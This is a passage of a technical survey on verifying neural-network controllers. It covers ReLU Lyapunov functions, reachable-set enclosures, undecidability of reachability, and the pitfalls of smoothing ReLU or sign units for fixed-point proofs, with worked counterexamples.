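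The gradient is still hard to handle for a verifier that works with boxes. The chain rule includes the slope of each ReLU in V, which jumps between 0 and 1. If a kink runs diagonally through a box, halving the box always leaves some smaller boxes that straddle the kink. The verifier accepts these only if V would decrease for every slope between 0 and 1, which is stronger than the actual decrease condition.

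### Switching controllers

If the controller itself jumps, checking each side of the switching surface separately can give a false proof. Take a relay, a controller that pushes with full force towards x = 0:

x′ = −1 if x > 0, x′ = 1 if x < 0, and y′ = y.

A function that decreases on both sides of a switching surface can still increase along it. For the relay system x′ = −sign(x), y′ = y, the function V = 2|x| + |y| changes at the rate −2 + |y| on both sides of x = 0, so it falls at a rate of at least 1 where |x| and |y| are at most 1. But from (0.1, 0.1), the state reaches x = 0 after 0.1 seconds, and the relay then keeps it on that surface while y grows exponentially. V falls from 0.3 to 0.11, then rises back above 0.3 about 1.1 seconds after the start.

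The sliding run is a Filippov solution, whose velocity is an average of the velocities on the two sides. The verifier can rule out this error by testing the gradient of each adjoining piece of V against the velocities on both sides of the surface. At a point with x = 0 and y > 0, the right-hand gradient is (2, 1) and the left-hand velocity is (1, y). Their dot product is 2 + y, which is positive, so the test rejects V.

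This test is stricter than necessary. If the second equation were y′ = −y, the system would be stable, but the same V would still fail because 2 − y is positive for small y. The kink in V lies along the switching surface, so the two gradients there point in opposite x-directions. The function V = x² + y² has the same gradient, (0, 2y), on both sides of the surface. The product of that gradient with either velocity is −2y², so this function passes the test everywhere on the surface except at the target. It is therefore better to keep the kinks of V away from the controller's jumps, or to test only the average velocity with which the state slides.

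The discrete-time condition detects the original error without any special rule. An explicit Euler step of length h moves a state from x = h/2 to x = −h/2, so |x| stays the same while |y| grows, and V rises.

### Cutting the state space along the kinks of V

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that trains and verifies ReLU Lyapunov functions V for continuous-time systems. The program divides the state space exactly along the kinks of V rather than into boxes, so the gradient of V is constant on each piece. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the system's own equations, which the program doesn't replace with a piecewise-linear approximation.

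The algorithm starts from one piece and crosses each of its faces to find the neighbouring pieces. For a deep network, it subdivides the first layer's pieces along the kinks of the second layer, then repeats this for each later layer. Subdividing one piece never affects another, so different processors can handle different pieces.

V is affine on each piece, so its smallest value there occurs at a corner, and the program can prove that V is positive by evaluating it only at the corners. To prove that V decreases, the program bounds the system's equations with linear functions and uses branch and bound where these bounds are too loose. If a piece fails, the program adds the failing state to the training data and trains V again. On an early candidate V for the Lorenz system, it found a counterexample in each of 221 pieces in under 12 seconds, whereas the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck stop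 after finding one.

| System | State variables | Pieces of V | Training and proof | Proof alone | α,β-CROWN on the same V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system with no polynomial Lyapunov function | 2 | 73 | 8.3 s | 3.1 s | 9.8 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s |
| Lorenz system, in a non-chaotic setting | 3 | 10,868 | 43 s | 11.7 s | 32.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 s | 143 s | Over an hour |
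| Epidemic in a network of ten nodes | 10 | 107 | 77 s | About 3 s | Over an hour |

The robot arm result is the most impressive, because the controller has four layers of 64 units and none of the three rival methods Yarbrough and colleagues tried produced a usable certificate. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, at 8.4 seconds. The networks for V are small, with at most 48 neurons, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly with network size.

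The claimed speed-up of more than 150 times in enumerating pieces comes from a single network for aircraft collision warnings. Hyperlyve took 8.0 seconds, compared with 1,212 for the tool Relucent and 350 for another tool, RPM, so it was about 44 times as fast as RPM. On three small networks, another tool was faster than Hyperlyve. On the largest network, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while Relucent and RPM both ran out of time after an hour.

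Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking whether a given ReLU network V satisfies the positivity condition is co-NP-complete, and that the same holds for the decrease condition. A single state can show that V is invalid, but no known method can always show quickly that no such state exists. This hardness is what one would expect from ReLU verification. For the decrease condition, membership in co-NP assumes that a counterexample can be written down and evaluated exactly in polynomial time, which is not obvious if the system's equations contain sines.

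### What the Hyperlyve proofs cover

Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the closed loop is C1, and both of their neural controllers use tanh, which is smooth, so the kinks are only in V. The argument for checking each piece up to its boundary suggests that the method would also work for a ReLU controller, but they do not test this in their experiments.

They claim a stronger result as their main theorem, that a C1 system is stable if V strictly decreases in the interior of every piece. They argue that if the system were unstable, a trajectory would have to circle along the boundaries between pieces and turn sharp corners there, which is impossible in a C1 system. This argument fails with three or more state variables, because a boundary can then contain a flat face in which a trajectory can circle without meeting a corner.

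Let m be the largest of |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₃|, and let V = m + max(0, m − 1), which a ReLU network can compute exactly. One of its kinks is the surface of the cube m = 1. Now take

x′ = −φ(x)·x + ψ(x)·(−x₂, x₁, 0), with φ(x) = (x₃ − 1)² + (x₁² + x₂² − ¼)².

The function φ is zero on a circle of radius ½ in the top face of the cube, and the first term pulls the state towards the origin everywhere else. The second term rotates the state about the vertical axis, and ψ is smooth, positive on the circle, and zero except very close to it. V depends only on x₃ near the circle, so the rotation doesn't change V. V therefore strictly decreases in the interior of every piece, and the origin is the only equilibrium, but a trajectory that starts on the circle goes around it forever.

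The theorem is easy to repair by including the boundaries. Here the decrease is zero on the circle, so V fails a check of the closed pieces. The linear programs that tighten Hyperlyve's bounds also cover the boundaries, so Hyperlyve would not certify this example.

A more practical gap is that runs can leave the region where V falls. For the polynomial system in the table,

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂,

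the region is the square from −10 to 10 in each coordinate. The run from (10, 10) leaves it immediately, and x₁ rises to about 8,100 before it returns. This system does converge from everywhere, but a Lyapunov function on the square cannot prove it for that run. It proves convergence only from level sets of V that fit inside the square. Yarbrough and colleagues describe their certified region as larger than those of two rival methods, but the rivals certify a region of attraction, which is a stronger claim.

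Hyperlyve excludes states within 10⁻⁶ of the target in every coordinate. Yarbrough and colleagues put the excluded radius at about 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 0.1 for three rivals. Hyperlyve also skips any piece whose largest inscribed ball has a radius below a numerical threshold. In exact arithmetic such a piece would still need checking, so a rigorous proof would have to show separately that the checked pieces cover the region.

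### Replacing the plant with a ReLU network

LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark from the neural-network verification competition, takes the opposite approach to Hyperlyve. It replaces a quadrotor's dynamics with a ReLU network, so the Lyapunov condition contains only one kind of nonlinearity. This suits verifiers that specialize in ReLUs, but any proof applies only to the network's approximation of the quadrotor.

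Transferring the result to the original equations requires a bound e on the difference between their next state and the approximation's. If V has Lipschitz constant L, the true next value of V is at most L·e higher than the computed one. The decrease of κ·V exceeds this error only where V is greater than L·e/κ. With L = 1, κ = 0.1 and e = 0.001, the approximation error alone prevents the proof from establishing convergence in the region around the target where V is below 0.01.

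Results on such problems depend heavily on how a tool discards parts of the state space. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team states that a new technique for cutting away settled parts of a box more than halved both problem size and running time on neural Lyapunov functions. This is the team's own figure, and a separate paper on the technique was still in submission at the time of the report.

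### Reachable sets at a kink

A reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can be in after a given number of steps from a given set of starting states. Tools usually compute an enclosure, a somewhat larger set that contains the reachable set. If the enclosure contains no forbidden state at any step up to that number, the system is safe for that many steps. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the forbidden states in the enclosure.

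Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that every tool in the nonlinear category of ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for reachability tools, has used Taylor expansions for the last five years. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near one point by a polynomial built from the function's derivatives there, and a bound on the remainder makes the approximation rigorous.

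Taylor expansion doesn't work well at a ReLU. If the set is [−1, 1] and the expansion is around 0.1, the resulting polynomial is x, because the higher derivatives are zero. Its error at −1 is 1, and raising the degree doesn't reduce it. The ReLU has no first derivative at 0, so it can't be expanded there.

Other methods approximate the ReLU by a polynomial over the whole interval. On [−1, 1], the ReLU lies within 1/4 of the line 0.5x + 1/4 and within 1/16 of the parabola 0.5x² + 0.5x + 1/16. By a classical result of Sergei Bernstein, the best polynomial of degree n has an error of about 0.14/n, so reducing the error tenfold requires about ten times the degree.

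A zonotope is a convenient set to use with such a line. It consists of a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, with each multiplier between −1 and 1, and it keeps track of which uncertainties are shared. In the running example with c = 0.5 and the original weight of 1.2, write the states in [0.9, 1.1] as x = 1 + 0.1α. The ReLU's input is 0.1α, so its output is 0.05α + 0.025 + 0.025β, where β is a new multiplier that covers the error. The next state is

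x⁺ = 0.97 − 0.01α − 0.03β,

which gives the range [0.93, 1.01]. The true range is [0.93, 1], and interval arithmetic gives [0.83, 1.05]. The zonotope does better because it recognizes that the two terms containing α nearly cancel. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the multipliers, so it can use the parabola.

Splitting the set at every kink avoids the approximation. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, and NNV, a tool that Kaulen and colleagues describe, can compute such sets exactly. The difficulty is the number of polyhedra, since each kink that crosses one can divide it in two.

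A Lipschitz constant L gives the simplest enclosure, since a ball of radius r around a state maps into a ball of radius L·r around the next state. This bound needs no derivative and holds at any kink, but it ignores the direction in which the map stretches on each side. In the version of the running example with weight 2, L is 1.5, so the enclosure of a ball of radius 0.01 around the fixed point grows to radius 33 in 20 steps, although the actual runs stay within 0.015 of the fixed point.

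### Steep switches

Many controllers blend two modes of control with a sigmoid gate, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 near a threshold, over a range that depends on a parameter τ. Xie and Alanwar show that Taylor expansions handle such a gate well only on narrow sets, even though it has derivatives of every order.

The gate's denominator is never zero for real inputs, but it is zero at complex inputs a distance πτ from the real axis. A Taylor expansion of the gate converges only within the largest disc around its centre that avoids these points. For an expansion around a state at distance m from the threshold, the disc's radius is √(m² + π²τ²), which is smallest on the switching surface. On a set that extends beyond this disc, raising the expansion's degree makes the bound worse.

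Chebyshev polynomials fit the function over the whole interval, so they are not limited by the Taylor series' radius of convergence, though a steeper gate needs a higher degree. For τ = 0.01, the Taylor series at the threshold has a radius of about 0.031, so no degree is adequate for an interval extending 0.1 to either side. On that interval, each additional degree reduces the error of a Chebyshev approximation by a factor of about 1.36, so about 22 additional degrees reduce it by a factor of 1,000.

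In Xie and Alanwar's measurements, the Chebyshev method overtook the Taylor limit at a degree of about 20. For some closed loops, it also proved specifications that the Taylor method left undecided. For polynomial systems, the two methods gave identical results in all 280 comparisons because a polynomial zonotope represents these systems exactly. The experiments used smooth gates, so they don't show how much either method would gain on a ReLU controller.

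### Reachable sets at a threshold

At a real jump, the tool can either split the set at the threshold and follow each part with its own branch, or enclose the results of both branches in a single larger set.

The thermostat-like rule from earlier shows the difference between keeping the two results separate and merging them. It maps x to 0.5x + 1 below the threshold at 1, and to 0.5x otherwise. Starting from [0.9, 1.1], splitting at the threshold gives two intervals, about [1.45, 1.5] and [0.5, 0.55]. After another step they are [0.725, 0.75] and [1.25, 1.275]. Neither interval ever contains the threshold again, so no more splits are needed, and both shrink towards the cycle between 2/3 and 4/3. If the tool instead encloses both results in one interval at each step, it gets [0.5, 1.5] after the first step and the same interval at every later step.

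This rule needs only one split because it halves distances. A closed loop that stretches distances can carry the pieces back across the threshold, and each crossing may double their number. After 30 steps there could be a billion pieces. Merging some of them keeps the number manageable, but the merged sets also include states between the original pieces that no run reaches.

Reachable sets have an advantage at a jump. The tool only has to enclose the output of each branch, so the proof doesn't require continuity.

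### Unlimited time

A reachable-set calculation covers a fixed number of steps. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no program can decide, for every closed loop, whether a run can ever reach a forbidden state. This holds even if the plant just copies the controller's output into the next state, the system has a single starting state, and the network has integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

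The proof uses a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no program can decide for every such machine whether it will stop.

The network stores the two counters and the current line number as its state, and each pass through the network executes one instruction. Subtraction is just max(c − 1, 0), a ReLU. To run only the instruction on the current line, the network needs a function that is 1 for that line number and 0 for every other. The combination

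max(0, p − k + 1) − 2·max(0, p − k) + max(0, p − k − 1)

does this for whole numbers p, where k is the line in question. The machine stops exactly when the closed loop reaches the last line, so a program that decided reachability would also decide whether the machine stops.

The counters in this proof can grow without bound, but keeping the state in a bounded region doesn't help. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, obtain the same result for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer whose states stay between 0 and 1. They store the contents of a computer's memory in the digits of a single number. The difficulty depends on the number of steps:

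| Time allowed | Difficulty of deciding whether some run reaches the target set |
|---|---|
| A number of steps comparable to the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| Up to exponentially many steps | NEXP-complete, a much harder class |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The problem is also hard for smooth activations. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version with a small error tolerance is still NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and many other activations, with six units per layer and the shortest of these time limits.

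These results concern artificial networks and exact real numbers. They mean that no tool, however fast, can settle the question for every controller, although a tool may still settle it for a particular one. A controller that runs in floating point has finitely many states, so a program could in principle try them all, but three 64-bit numbers already allow about 10⁵⁸ combinations.

Showing that a system is unsafe is easier than proving it safe. If the run from a single starting state reaches a forbidden state, simulation with exact arithmetic will eventually find it. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this result to sets of starting states for a class of plants that includes systems switching between several linear modes. If the system is safe, the search may continue forever without proving it.

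### Using the proofs together

A Lyapunov function V, when one exists, can prove stability for unlimited time. It also rules out any other fixed point or periodic orbit in its region, because V cannot fall at every step and return to its starting value. A fixed-point proof can therefore show that no such function exists on a given region. For example, Landajuela's formula has a proved 28-step orbit with explicit Euler at a step size of 0.05, so no Lyapunov function for the upright position can exist on a region containing that orbit. Without that proof, a failed search might only mean that the network for V was too small.

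Reachable sets can also prove safety for unlimited time. If the enclosure after k steps lies inside the starting set, every later state lies in one of the enclosures already computed, so the system is always safe if these enclosures avoid the forbidden states. If the closed loop is continuous and the starting set is a box, Brouwer's theorem also implies that some state in the box returns to itself after k steps. The safety result still holds if the closed loop has jumps, but Brouwer's theorem no longer applies.

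For an unstable orbit, a Newton-type proof is still the better tool, because an enclosure that starts from a small box around the orbit usually grows too large to prove anything.

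## Replacing non-smooth operations in the controller by smooth ones

A controller built only from smooth operations has no kinks that could make a smoothness check fail. The Newton-type theorem for C1 maps can therefore apply even where a ReLU controller would have its fixed point exactly on a kink.

An engineer can train and deploy a controller with smooth units, so the proof applies to the controller that runs. Alternatively, a prover can replace the ReLUs in a finished controller with smooth units only for the proof. The proof then applies to the smooth version, and the prover still has to show that the result carries over to the original.

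### The usual formulas

The standard replacement for ReLU is softplus,

s(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)),

which the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents as a version of ReLU without the kink. A larger β makes the bend sharper. Softplus lies above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals ln 2/β. Its slope stays between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most β/4, as *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. The second derivative matters because it limits how much the Jacobian can change inside a box, which is what the bound Z2 measures.

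| Original | Smooth replacement | Largest error | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Softplus s(z) | ln 2/β | β/4 |
| ReLU | Bent-ReLU, z/2 + √(γ + z²/4) | √γ | 1/(4√γ) |
| ReLU | Quadratic rounding, (z + δ)²/(4δ) for \|z\| ≤ δ, ReLU elsewhere | δ/4 | 1/(2δ) |
| Clip to [−2, 2] | −2 + s(a + 2) − s(a − 2) | Just under ln 2/β | Just under β/4 |
| sign(x) | tanh(βx) | 1, for every β | About 0.77·β² |
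| 1/x | x/(x² + ε) | Unbounded near 0, below ε/d³ for \|x\| ≥ d | About 1.46/ε^1.5 |

(The second derivative of the quadratic rounding jumps at ±δ, but the function is C1, which is all the theorem needs.)

For each of the three ReLU replacements, the largest error times the largest second derivative is a constant: about 0.17 for softplus, 0.25 for Bent-ReLU and 0.125 for the quadratic rounding. Adjusting the parameter to reduce one therefore increases the other. Bent-ReLU also approaches ReLU more slowly than softplus does away from the kink. When both have a largest error of 0.01, Bent-ReLU is still off by 0.0003 at a distance of 0.29 from the kink, while softplus is off by about 2·10⁻¹¹.

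The counterpart of softplus for the maximum of n values is log-sum-exp, (1/β)·ln(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₙ)), which exceeds the maximum by at most (ln n)/β. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), a complexity theory paper, uses this bound for circuits of nested maxima, where each level of nesting adds its own error.

For operations with jumps or poles, however, no parameter makes the error small everywhere. At a distance d from the threshold, tanh(βx) differs from sign(x) by less than 2e^(−2βd), which shrinks quickly as β grows. But at the threshold, tanh(βx) is 0 for every β, while the original rule outputs 1 or −1.

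### Errors in a deep network

Each layer passes on the errors of the previous layer and adds its own. Softplus never increases the distance between two inputs, so a unit's error is at most ln 2/β plus the sum of its inputs' errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) applies this bound layer by layer and then chooses β large enough for a required accuracy. Its formula holds as printed when the weights are non-negative, but weights of mixed sign have to be replaced by their absolute values.

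The bound can be large for a wide controller. If the layers have 400 and 300 units, as in the large cart-pole controller, and every weight after the first layer again has size 0.05, then a second-layer unit has an error of up to (1 + 400·0.05)·ln 2/β = 21·ln 2/β, and the output has an error of up to 300·0.05·21·ln 2/β ≈ 218/β. Guaranteeing an output error of at most 0.001 requires β ≈ 218,000, and each unit's second derivative can then reach about 55,000. The true error is usually much smaller, because most units are far from their kinks and errors of opposite sign cancel. To take advantage of this, the prover has to bound the error on the box in question instead of everywhere.

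### A correct proof about the wrong controller

The running example with c = 0.5 has its fixed point at x = 1, exactly on the kink. Replacing the ReLU by softplus gives

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5 − 1.2·s(x − 1).

With β = 100, this map has its fixed point at about 0.9915, and the Newton-type theorem now applies. The slope of G at the fixed point is about 0.859, so A ≈ 1.165. At the candidate x̄ = 0.9915, Y is about 0.00002. The second derivative is at most 1.2·β/4 = 30, so with r* = 0.001 we get Z2 ≤ 1.165·30·0.001 ≈ 0.035. The smoothed closed loop therefore has exactly one fixed point within 0.001 of 0.9915.

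The original closed loop has no fixed point in the box. Its only fixed point is 0.0085 away from the candidate, more than eight times the box's radius. The slope at the smoothed fixed point is about 0.14, which would suggest that errors shrink sevenfold at each step, but the original has slopes of 0.5 and −0.7 on the two sides of the kink.

Smoothing a finished network can still be reasonable when nobody needs a guarantee. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces ReLU with softplus to study how a network's inputs interact, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. Its theorem for a one-layer network gives an upper bound on the number of gradient evaluations that grows as β², so even here a closer approximation to ReLU (a larger β) can require more evaluations.

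### Transfer when the closed loop is a contraction

Let g be the original closed loop, g̃ the smoothed one, and e an upper bound on the distance between g(x) and g̃(x). Suppose g̃ has a fixed point x̃, and g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1 on the ball of radius r = e/(1 − L) around x̃. For any x in that ball,

|g(x) − x̃| ≤ |g(x) − g(x̃)| + |g(x̃) − g̃(x̃)| ≤ L·r + e = r.

So g maps the ball into itself, and by the contraction theorem it has exactly one fixed point there. The fixed point has moved by at most e/(1 − L).

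In the running example, L = 0.7 and e = 1.2·ln 2/100 ≈ 0.0083, so the bound is 0.028, about three times the true distance of 0.0085. The derivation uses the error only at x̃, where softplus exceeds ReLU by 0.0036, less than the maximum of 0.0069. Using 0.0036 halves the bound to 0.014.

This transfer is rarely a reason to smooth a controller. If g is known to be a contraction on a region it maps into itself, the contraction theorem proves that g has a fixed point there without any smoothing. The argument is more useful when only g̃ has a known Lipschitz constant. The same calculation then shows that g maps the ball into itself. If g is also continuous, Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point, though it may not be unique.

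### Transfer through the Newton-type map

Closed loops that stretch distances need the other method. Let G̃(x) = x − g̃(x) be the smoothed equation, and let T̃(x) = x − A·G̃(x) be the map for which the prover has already computed Y, Z0 and Z2. The original controller gives the map T(x) = x − A·G(x), which differs from T̃(x) by A·(g(x) − g̃(x)). Let E be an upper bound on the size of this difference in the ball of radius r around x̄.

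The smoothed map sends a point of the ball to a point at most Y + (Z0 + Z2)·r away from x̄. The original map can send it at most E further. If

Y + E + (Z0 + Z2)·r ≤ r,

then T maps the ball into itself. T is continuous if the controller has kinks but no jumps, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point of T. Since Z0 < 1, A is invertible, and this point is a zero of G. The original closed loop therefore has a fixed point within r of x̄. Uniqueness doesn't carry over, because nothing in the argument limits the slopes of g.

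The same inequality also applies to periodic orbits when G is the stacked system. The smoothing error enters each equation only once, so it doesn't build up as it would in a simulation.

### Why a sharper softplus does not help

Suppose the candidate is so accurate that Y and Z0 are practically zero, and let D be the largest second derivative of the smoothed closed loop. In one dimension, Z2 is at most |A|·D·r, and the condition becomes

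E + |A|·D·r² ≤ r.

A radius satisfying this exists if and only if 4·|A|·D·E ≤ 1. In the running example, E is |A|·0.83/β and D is 0.3·β, so β cancels in their product. With |A| ≈ 1.165, the left side is about 1.35 for any β, so the transfer fails at both β = 100 and β = 1,000,000.

A change of scale shows why. Write x = 1 + t/β, so that t measures the distance from the kink in units of 1/β. The smoothed closed loop becomes

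t⁺ = 0.5t − 1.2·ln(1 + e^t),

which doesn't contain β at all. Raising β only shrinks the picture.

A better approximation or a tighter estimate does help. The table below shows the results of the same test for four replacements, each with a maximum second derivative of 25.

| Replacement for the ReLU | 4·\|A\|·D·E | Proved distance to the original fixed point | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent-ReLU, γ = 0.0001 | 2.41 | None, the test fails | 0.0130 |
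| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.35 | None, the test fails | 0.0085 |
| Quadratic rounding, δ = 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.0094 | 0.0059 |
| Softplus, β = 100, lowered by ln 2/(2β) | 0.52 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 |

Softplus is always too high, so lowering it by half its largest error halves the largest error. The shifted function is too high near the kink and too low elsewhere. Plain softplus also satisfies the condition if the prover estimates T̃ more carefully. The average change in slope between x̄ and another point is at most half of |A|·D·r, so the 4 in the condition becomes 2. The value is then 0.68, and the proved distance is about 0.012.

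Once a test passes, raising β tightens the result, because the proved distance shrinks in proportion to 1/β. Raising β can also make a transfer succeed when the fixed point is away from the kink. With c = 1 and β = 100, the closed loops differ by only about 2·10⁻¹⁵ at the fixed point, and the curvature there is negligible. But the original map passes the smoothness check in that case, so softplus is unnecessary. For a fixed point on the kink, the Krawczyk test with slopes in [0.5, 1.7] proved more than the softplus replacement did, with less work.

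### Fixed points that smoothing removes

A proof that a smoothed closed loop has no fixed point doesn't carry over either. Recall the map

x⁺ = 0.5x − μ + max(0, x),

which has two fixed points, at −2μ and 2μ, when μ is positive. With softplus in place of the ReLU, the fixed points exist only if μ ≥ ln 2/β. At β = 100 this threshold is 0.0069. For μ = 0.005, the original closed loop has fixed points at −0.01 and 0.01, while the smoothed one has none, and its state increases at every step without limit.

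### Fixed points that smoothing invents

Smoothing a jump can do the opposite. Take a relay-like controller,

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.3·sign(x), with sign(0) = 1.

There is no fixed point, because a positive one would have to satisfy 0.5x = −0.3, a negative one would have to satisfy 0.5x = 0.3, and zero maps to −0.3. Runs settle into alternating between 0.2 and −0.2.

Replacing sign(x) with tanh(βx) makes x = 0 a fixed point for every β, because tanh(0) = 0. The slope there is 0.5 − 0.3β, which lies between −1 and 1 for β below 5. With β = 4, the smoothed closed loop is a contraction, and every run converges to zero. A stability proof for the smoothed loop would be correct, but its conclusion would be false for the original loop.

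A large β hides the problem in simulation but does not remove it. With β = 20, the fixed point at zero is unstable, with slope −5.5, so simulated runs leave it and alternate between about 0.1999 and −0.1999. The simulations of the two controllers then look the same. A Newton-type proof does not depend on stability, so it still finds the fixed point at zero.

A prover using the transfer arguments must check continuity to reject this fixed point. With β = 4, the smoothed map has Lipschitz constant L = 0.7, the error is at most e = 0.3, and e/(1 − L) = 1. The original map sends [−1, 1] into itself, so all the numerical conditions hold, but Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the map has a jump. The periodic orbit can be transferred safely. Its states are 0.2 away from the threshold, where with β = 20 the two closed loops differ by only about 0.0002, and the original is affine around each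 state.

Smoothing a pole can create false fixed points in the same way. The map x + 1/x has no fixed point, but x + x/(x² + ε) has one at zero for every positive ε. In Landajuela's pendulum formula, replacing 1/cos θ by cos θ/(cos²θ + ε) makes the torque vary continuously between −2 and 2 near the horizontal position, where the original torque jumps. This happens to create no fixed point there, because holding the pendulum horizontal would take a torque of −5. The prover needs to check for false fixed points at each smoothed jump or pole.

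### A smooth certificate for a ReLU controller

Sometimes the theorem requires the certificate to be smooth, but not the controller. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng et al., 2020) trains a controller together with a barrier function B. B must be at most zero on the starting states, positive on the forbidden states, and decreasing along runs wherever B = 0. The theorem assumes that B is C1, so the paper builds B from Bent-ReLU units with γ = 0.0001. The controller keeps ordinary ReLU units and a hard clip because it only has to be Lipschitz.

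Zhao and colleagues used smooth units to satisfy the theorem, but these made the formulas hard for their solver, iSAT3, which works with intervals. They therefore replaced Bent-ReLU and its derivative with piecewise-linear approximations that have guaranteed error intervals. The approximations reintroduce kinks, but the error intervals allow results to be transferred to the smooth controller.

Errors in the gradient ∇B then made verification difficult. The condition to verify is ∇B·f < 0, where f is the velocity of the state. This product equals ‖∇B‖·‖f‖·cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. If the velocity is large, the product can be strongly negative even when the vectors are almost perpendicular. Suppose ‖∇B‖ = 1, ‖f‖ = 100 and cos φ = −0.01. The product is −1, but a 2% error in the gradient can change it to +1. The sign is guaranteed to be correct only if the relative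 error of the gradient is smaller than −cos φ.

Training for a more negative product doesn't fix this, because the network can lower the product where the velocity is large without changing the angle. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on the cosine of the angle. For the simpler case of a car following a straight path, a margin on the product was enough. The first controller failed verification with a margin of zero, and a retrained one passed with a margin of 0.01. Their controllers had five hidden units and their barrier networks had ten, so the experiments show how the difficulty arises but not how it grows with network size.

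Smoothing a maximum of safety constraints can avoid the transfer problem. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) combines five constraints, each satisfied where its function is at most 1, into one log-sum-exp barrier. Log-sum-exp is never below the maximum, so all five constraints hold wherever it is at most 1, and no error estimate is needed. The verified set is slightly smaller than the original one. The paper reports formally verifying the smoothed barrier for a wide range of smoothing parameter values.

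### Controllers that are smooth from the start

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, chose smooth units to suit a particular proof method. Sum-of-squares programming looks for a polynomial certificate and proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It needs the closed loop in the form of polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU has such a form, the complementarity conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. Softplus and tanh don't, because they contain exponentials. But changing the last condition to

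y·(y − z) = γ

gives exactly Bent-ReLU. In this method, a smooth unit is no harder to describe than a ReLU.

Their first example is a mass on a spring with a limited actuator force. The controller combines two Bent-ReLU units into a smooth clip,

u = b(v + 1) − b(v − 1) − 1,

where b is Bent-ReLU and v is a linear function of the state. The output always stays between −1 and 1. The plant contains a hard clip at the same limits, and since the controller never reaches them, the prover can delete that clip without any approximation. The drawback is a softer response. With γ ≈ 0.48, the smooth clip has a slope of only about 0.59 at zero, and Detailleur and colleagues multiplied the gains by 1.71 to compensate.

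They report a proof that every run converges to the target, using a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree four. But the solver works to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and the printed polynomial includes linear terms with coefficients of about 10⁻⁷. These terms make the function slightly negative at some states about 10⁻¹⁰ from the target. A fully rigorous proof would have to set them to zero and recheck the conditions in exact or interval arithmetic.

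For a controller already trained with tanh, Detailleur and colleagues propose the approximation cz/√(1 + (cz)²), with c = 1.171, plus an error band that contains the true tanh. The two functions differ by at most about 0.044, so the band must extend at least that far in both directions. As they write it, the band is just as wide at z = 0, where tanh is exactly zero. The description therefore allows a non-zero torque at the target, and in general it cannot be used to prove convergence to that point without a tighter condition near zero. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), a follow-up, again recommends smooth functions with exact polynomial descriptions for new controllers, and approximations derived from them for existing ones.

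Even this method does not require smooth units. In their second example, Detailleur and colleagues prove a region of attraction for a ReLU network with two layers of five units.

### Are smooth controllers easier to verify?

Published experiments don't settle whether smooth controllers are faster to verify than ReLU controllers. A useful experiment would train both kinds for the same task, with similar size and performance, and time the same verifier on each. Recent work comes close to this comparison but doesn't make it exactly.

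*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses tanh networks as barrier functions because tanh gave the largest provably safe sets. The method was much faster than SMT solvers on identical networks, which is evidence for linear bounds over SMT solving. The paper leaves out a direct comparison with methods for ReLU networks because its own networks use tanh, so the speed-up does not show that tanh networks are faster to verify than ReLU networks.

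Other groups have moved towards ReLU. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) keeps the non-smooth points and uses the fact that the barrier is affine for each activation pattern. The quadrotor benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues uses ReLU for the plant too, while Yarbrough and colleagues paired tanh controllers with ReLU Lyapunov functions.

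The choice between smooth and non-smooth operations matters less with general-purpose verifiers. α,β-CROWN accepts ReLU, hard clips, tanh and sigmoid in the same network. Li and colleagues give a test for contraction that compares g(x + δ) with g(x) for small δ instead of bounding a Jacobian. The test requires only that the closed loop is continuous, so a ReLU controller needs no smoothing. But their continuous-time Lyapunov theorem requires a differentiable Lyapunov function V, which is a reason to use smooth units in V.

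A rough calculation shows that smooth units could help a verifier that uses linear bounds when each unit's input range is narrow. If the range has width w and is centered on the kink, the upper linear bound on ReLU leaves a gap of up to w/4. For softplus, the gap is at most β·w²/32, which is less than w/4 only when w is less than 8/β. With β = 100, the range must be narrower than 0.08. When the range doesn't include the kink, ReLU is linear and has no gap, while softplus always has some.

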